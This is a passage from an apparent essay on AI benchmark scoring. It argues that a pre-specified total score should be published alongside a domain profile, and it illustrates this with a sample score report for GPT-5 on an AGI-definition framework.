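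A total is worth keeping partly because it can reveal a small overall improvement that no single domain score would show. In the example with nine domain scores of 80 and one of 5, each score had a standard error of 2 points, while their average had a standard error of 0.6. A profile also offers more chances to find a difference that isn't there. If two equally good models are compared in ten domains, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, and a developer could advertise the domain where it occurred. If a total is chosen before the test, there is only one comparison and so only one chance of a false alarm.

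Hofmann and colleagues provide some evidence that a single number can be useful if it is carefully estimated. On MMLU, they used the difficulty of each question to estimate a model's ability, and chose the next question to suit the model. These estimates fluctuated less during training than ordinary accuracy on randomly selected questions, and better predicted models' ranks on a related test, even with a fiftieth of the questions. The results support using a single number for each benchmark more than combining benchmarks into one, since putting six benchmarks on a single scale worked less well.

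People choosing between models have to combine the scores somehow. If the evaluator doesn't publish a total, readers will work out their own, and most will probably take the plain average without thinking about weights. An evaluator who publishes a total at least has to state the formula. On balance, a total is worth keeping, provided the evaluator fixes the rule in advance, ties it to a specific claim and prints the profile beside the total.

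### A model report for GPT-5

The 2025 results for GPT-5 contain enough information for most of such a report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and set-up | GPT-5 (2025) in "Auto" mode; people graded it by hand, with no fixed set of questions |
| Profile | Reading and writing 100, mathematics 100, general knowledge 90, on-the-spot reasoning 70, auditory processing 60, working memory 40, memory retrieval 40, visual processing 40, speed 30, memory storage 0 |
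| Arithmetic total | 57%, with ten equally weighted domains |
| Stricter total | 49%, a power mean with p = 0.5, the same weights and no floor constant |
| Weakest domain | Long-term memory storage, with no points in any of its three sub-skills |
| Sampling and grading error | Unknown; one extra point for memory storage would raise the arithmetic total to 58% and the stricter total to 54% |
| Range across rules | 14% to 61% over 12 combinations of exponent, sub-skill weights and memory grouping |
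| Untested abilities | Physical skills; as an eleventh equal domain, they would put the arithmetic total between 52% and 61% |
| Claim | GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to the abilities of a well-educated adult. |

A reader who wants to compare the stricter total with Fourati's figures would also need the AGI-AUC, which is about 23%.

The claim deliberately leaves out tasks that need several abilities at once, because nobody measured GPT-5's success on a sample of them. The 57% is also not meant as an upper or lower bound on anything.

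Estimating the missing error figure would take fairly little work. A second team could grade the 47 sub-skills without seeing the first team's marks, using new questions and several attempts at each. The differences between the two sets of marks would show how much the total depends on the grader and the choice of questions. The team should start with memory storage, where a single point has the largest effect on a strict total.
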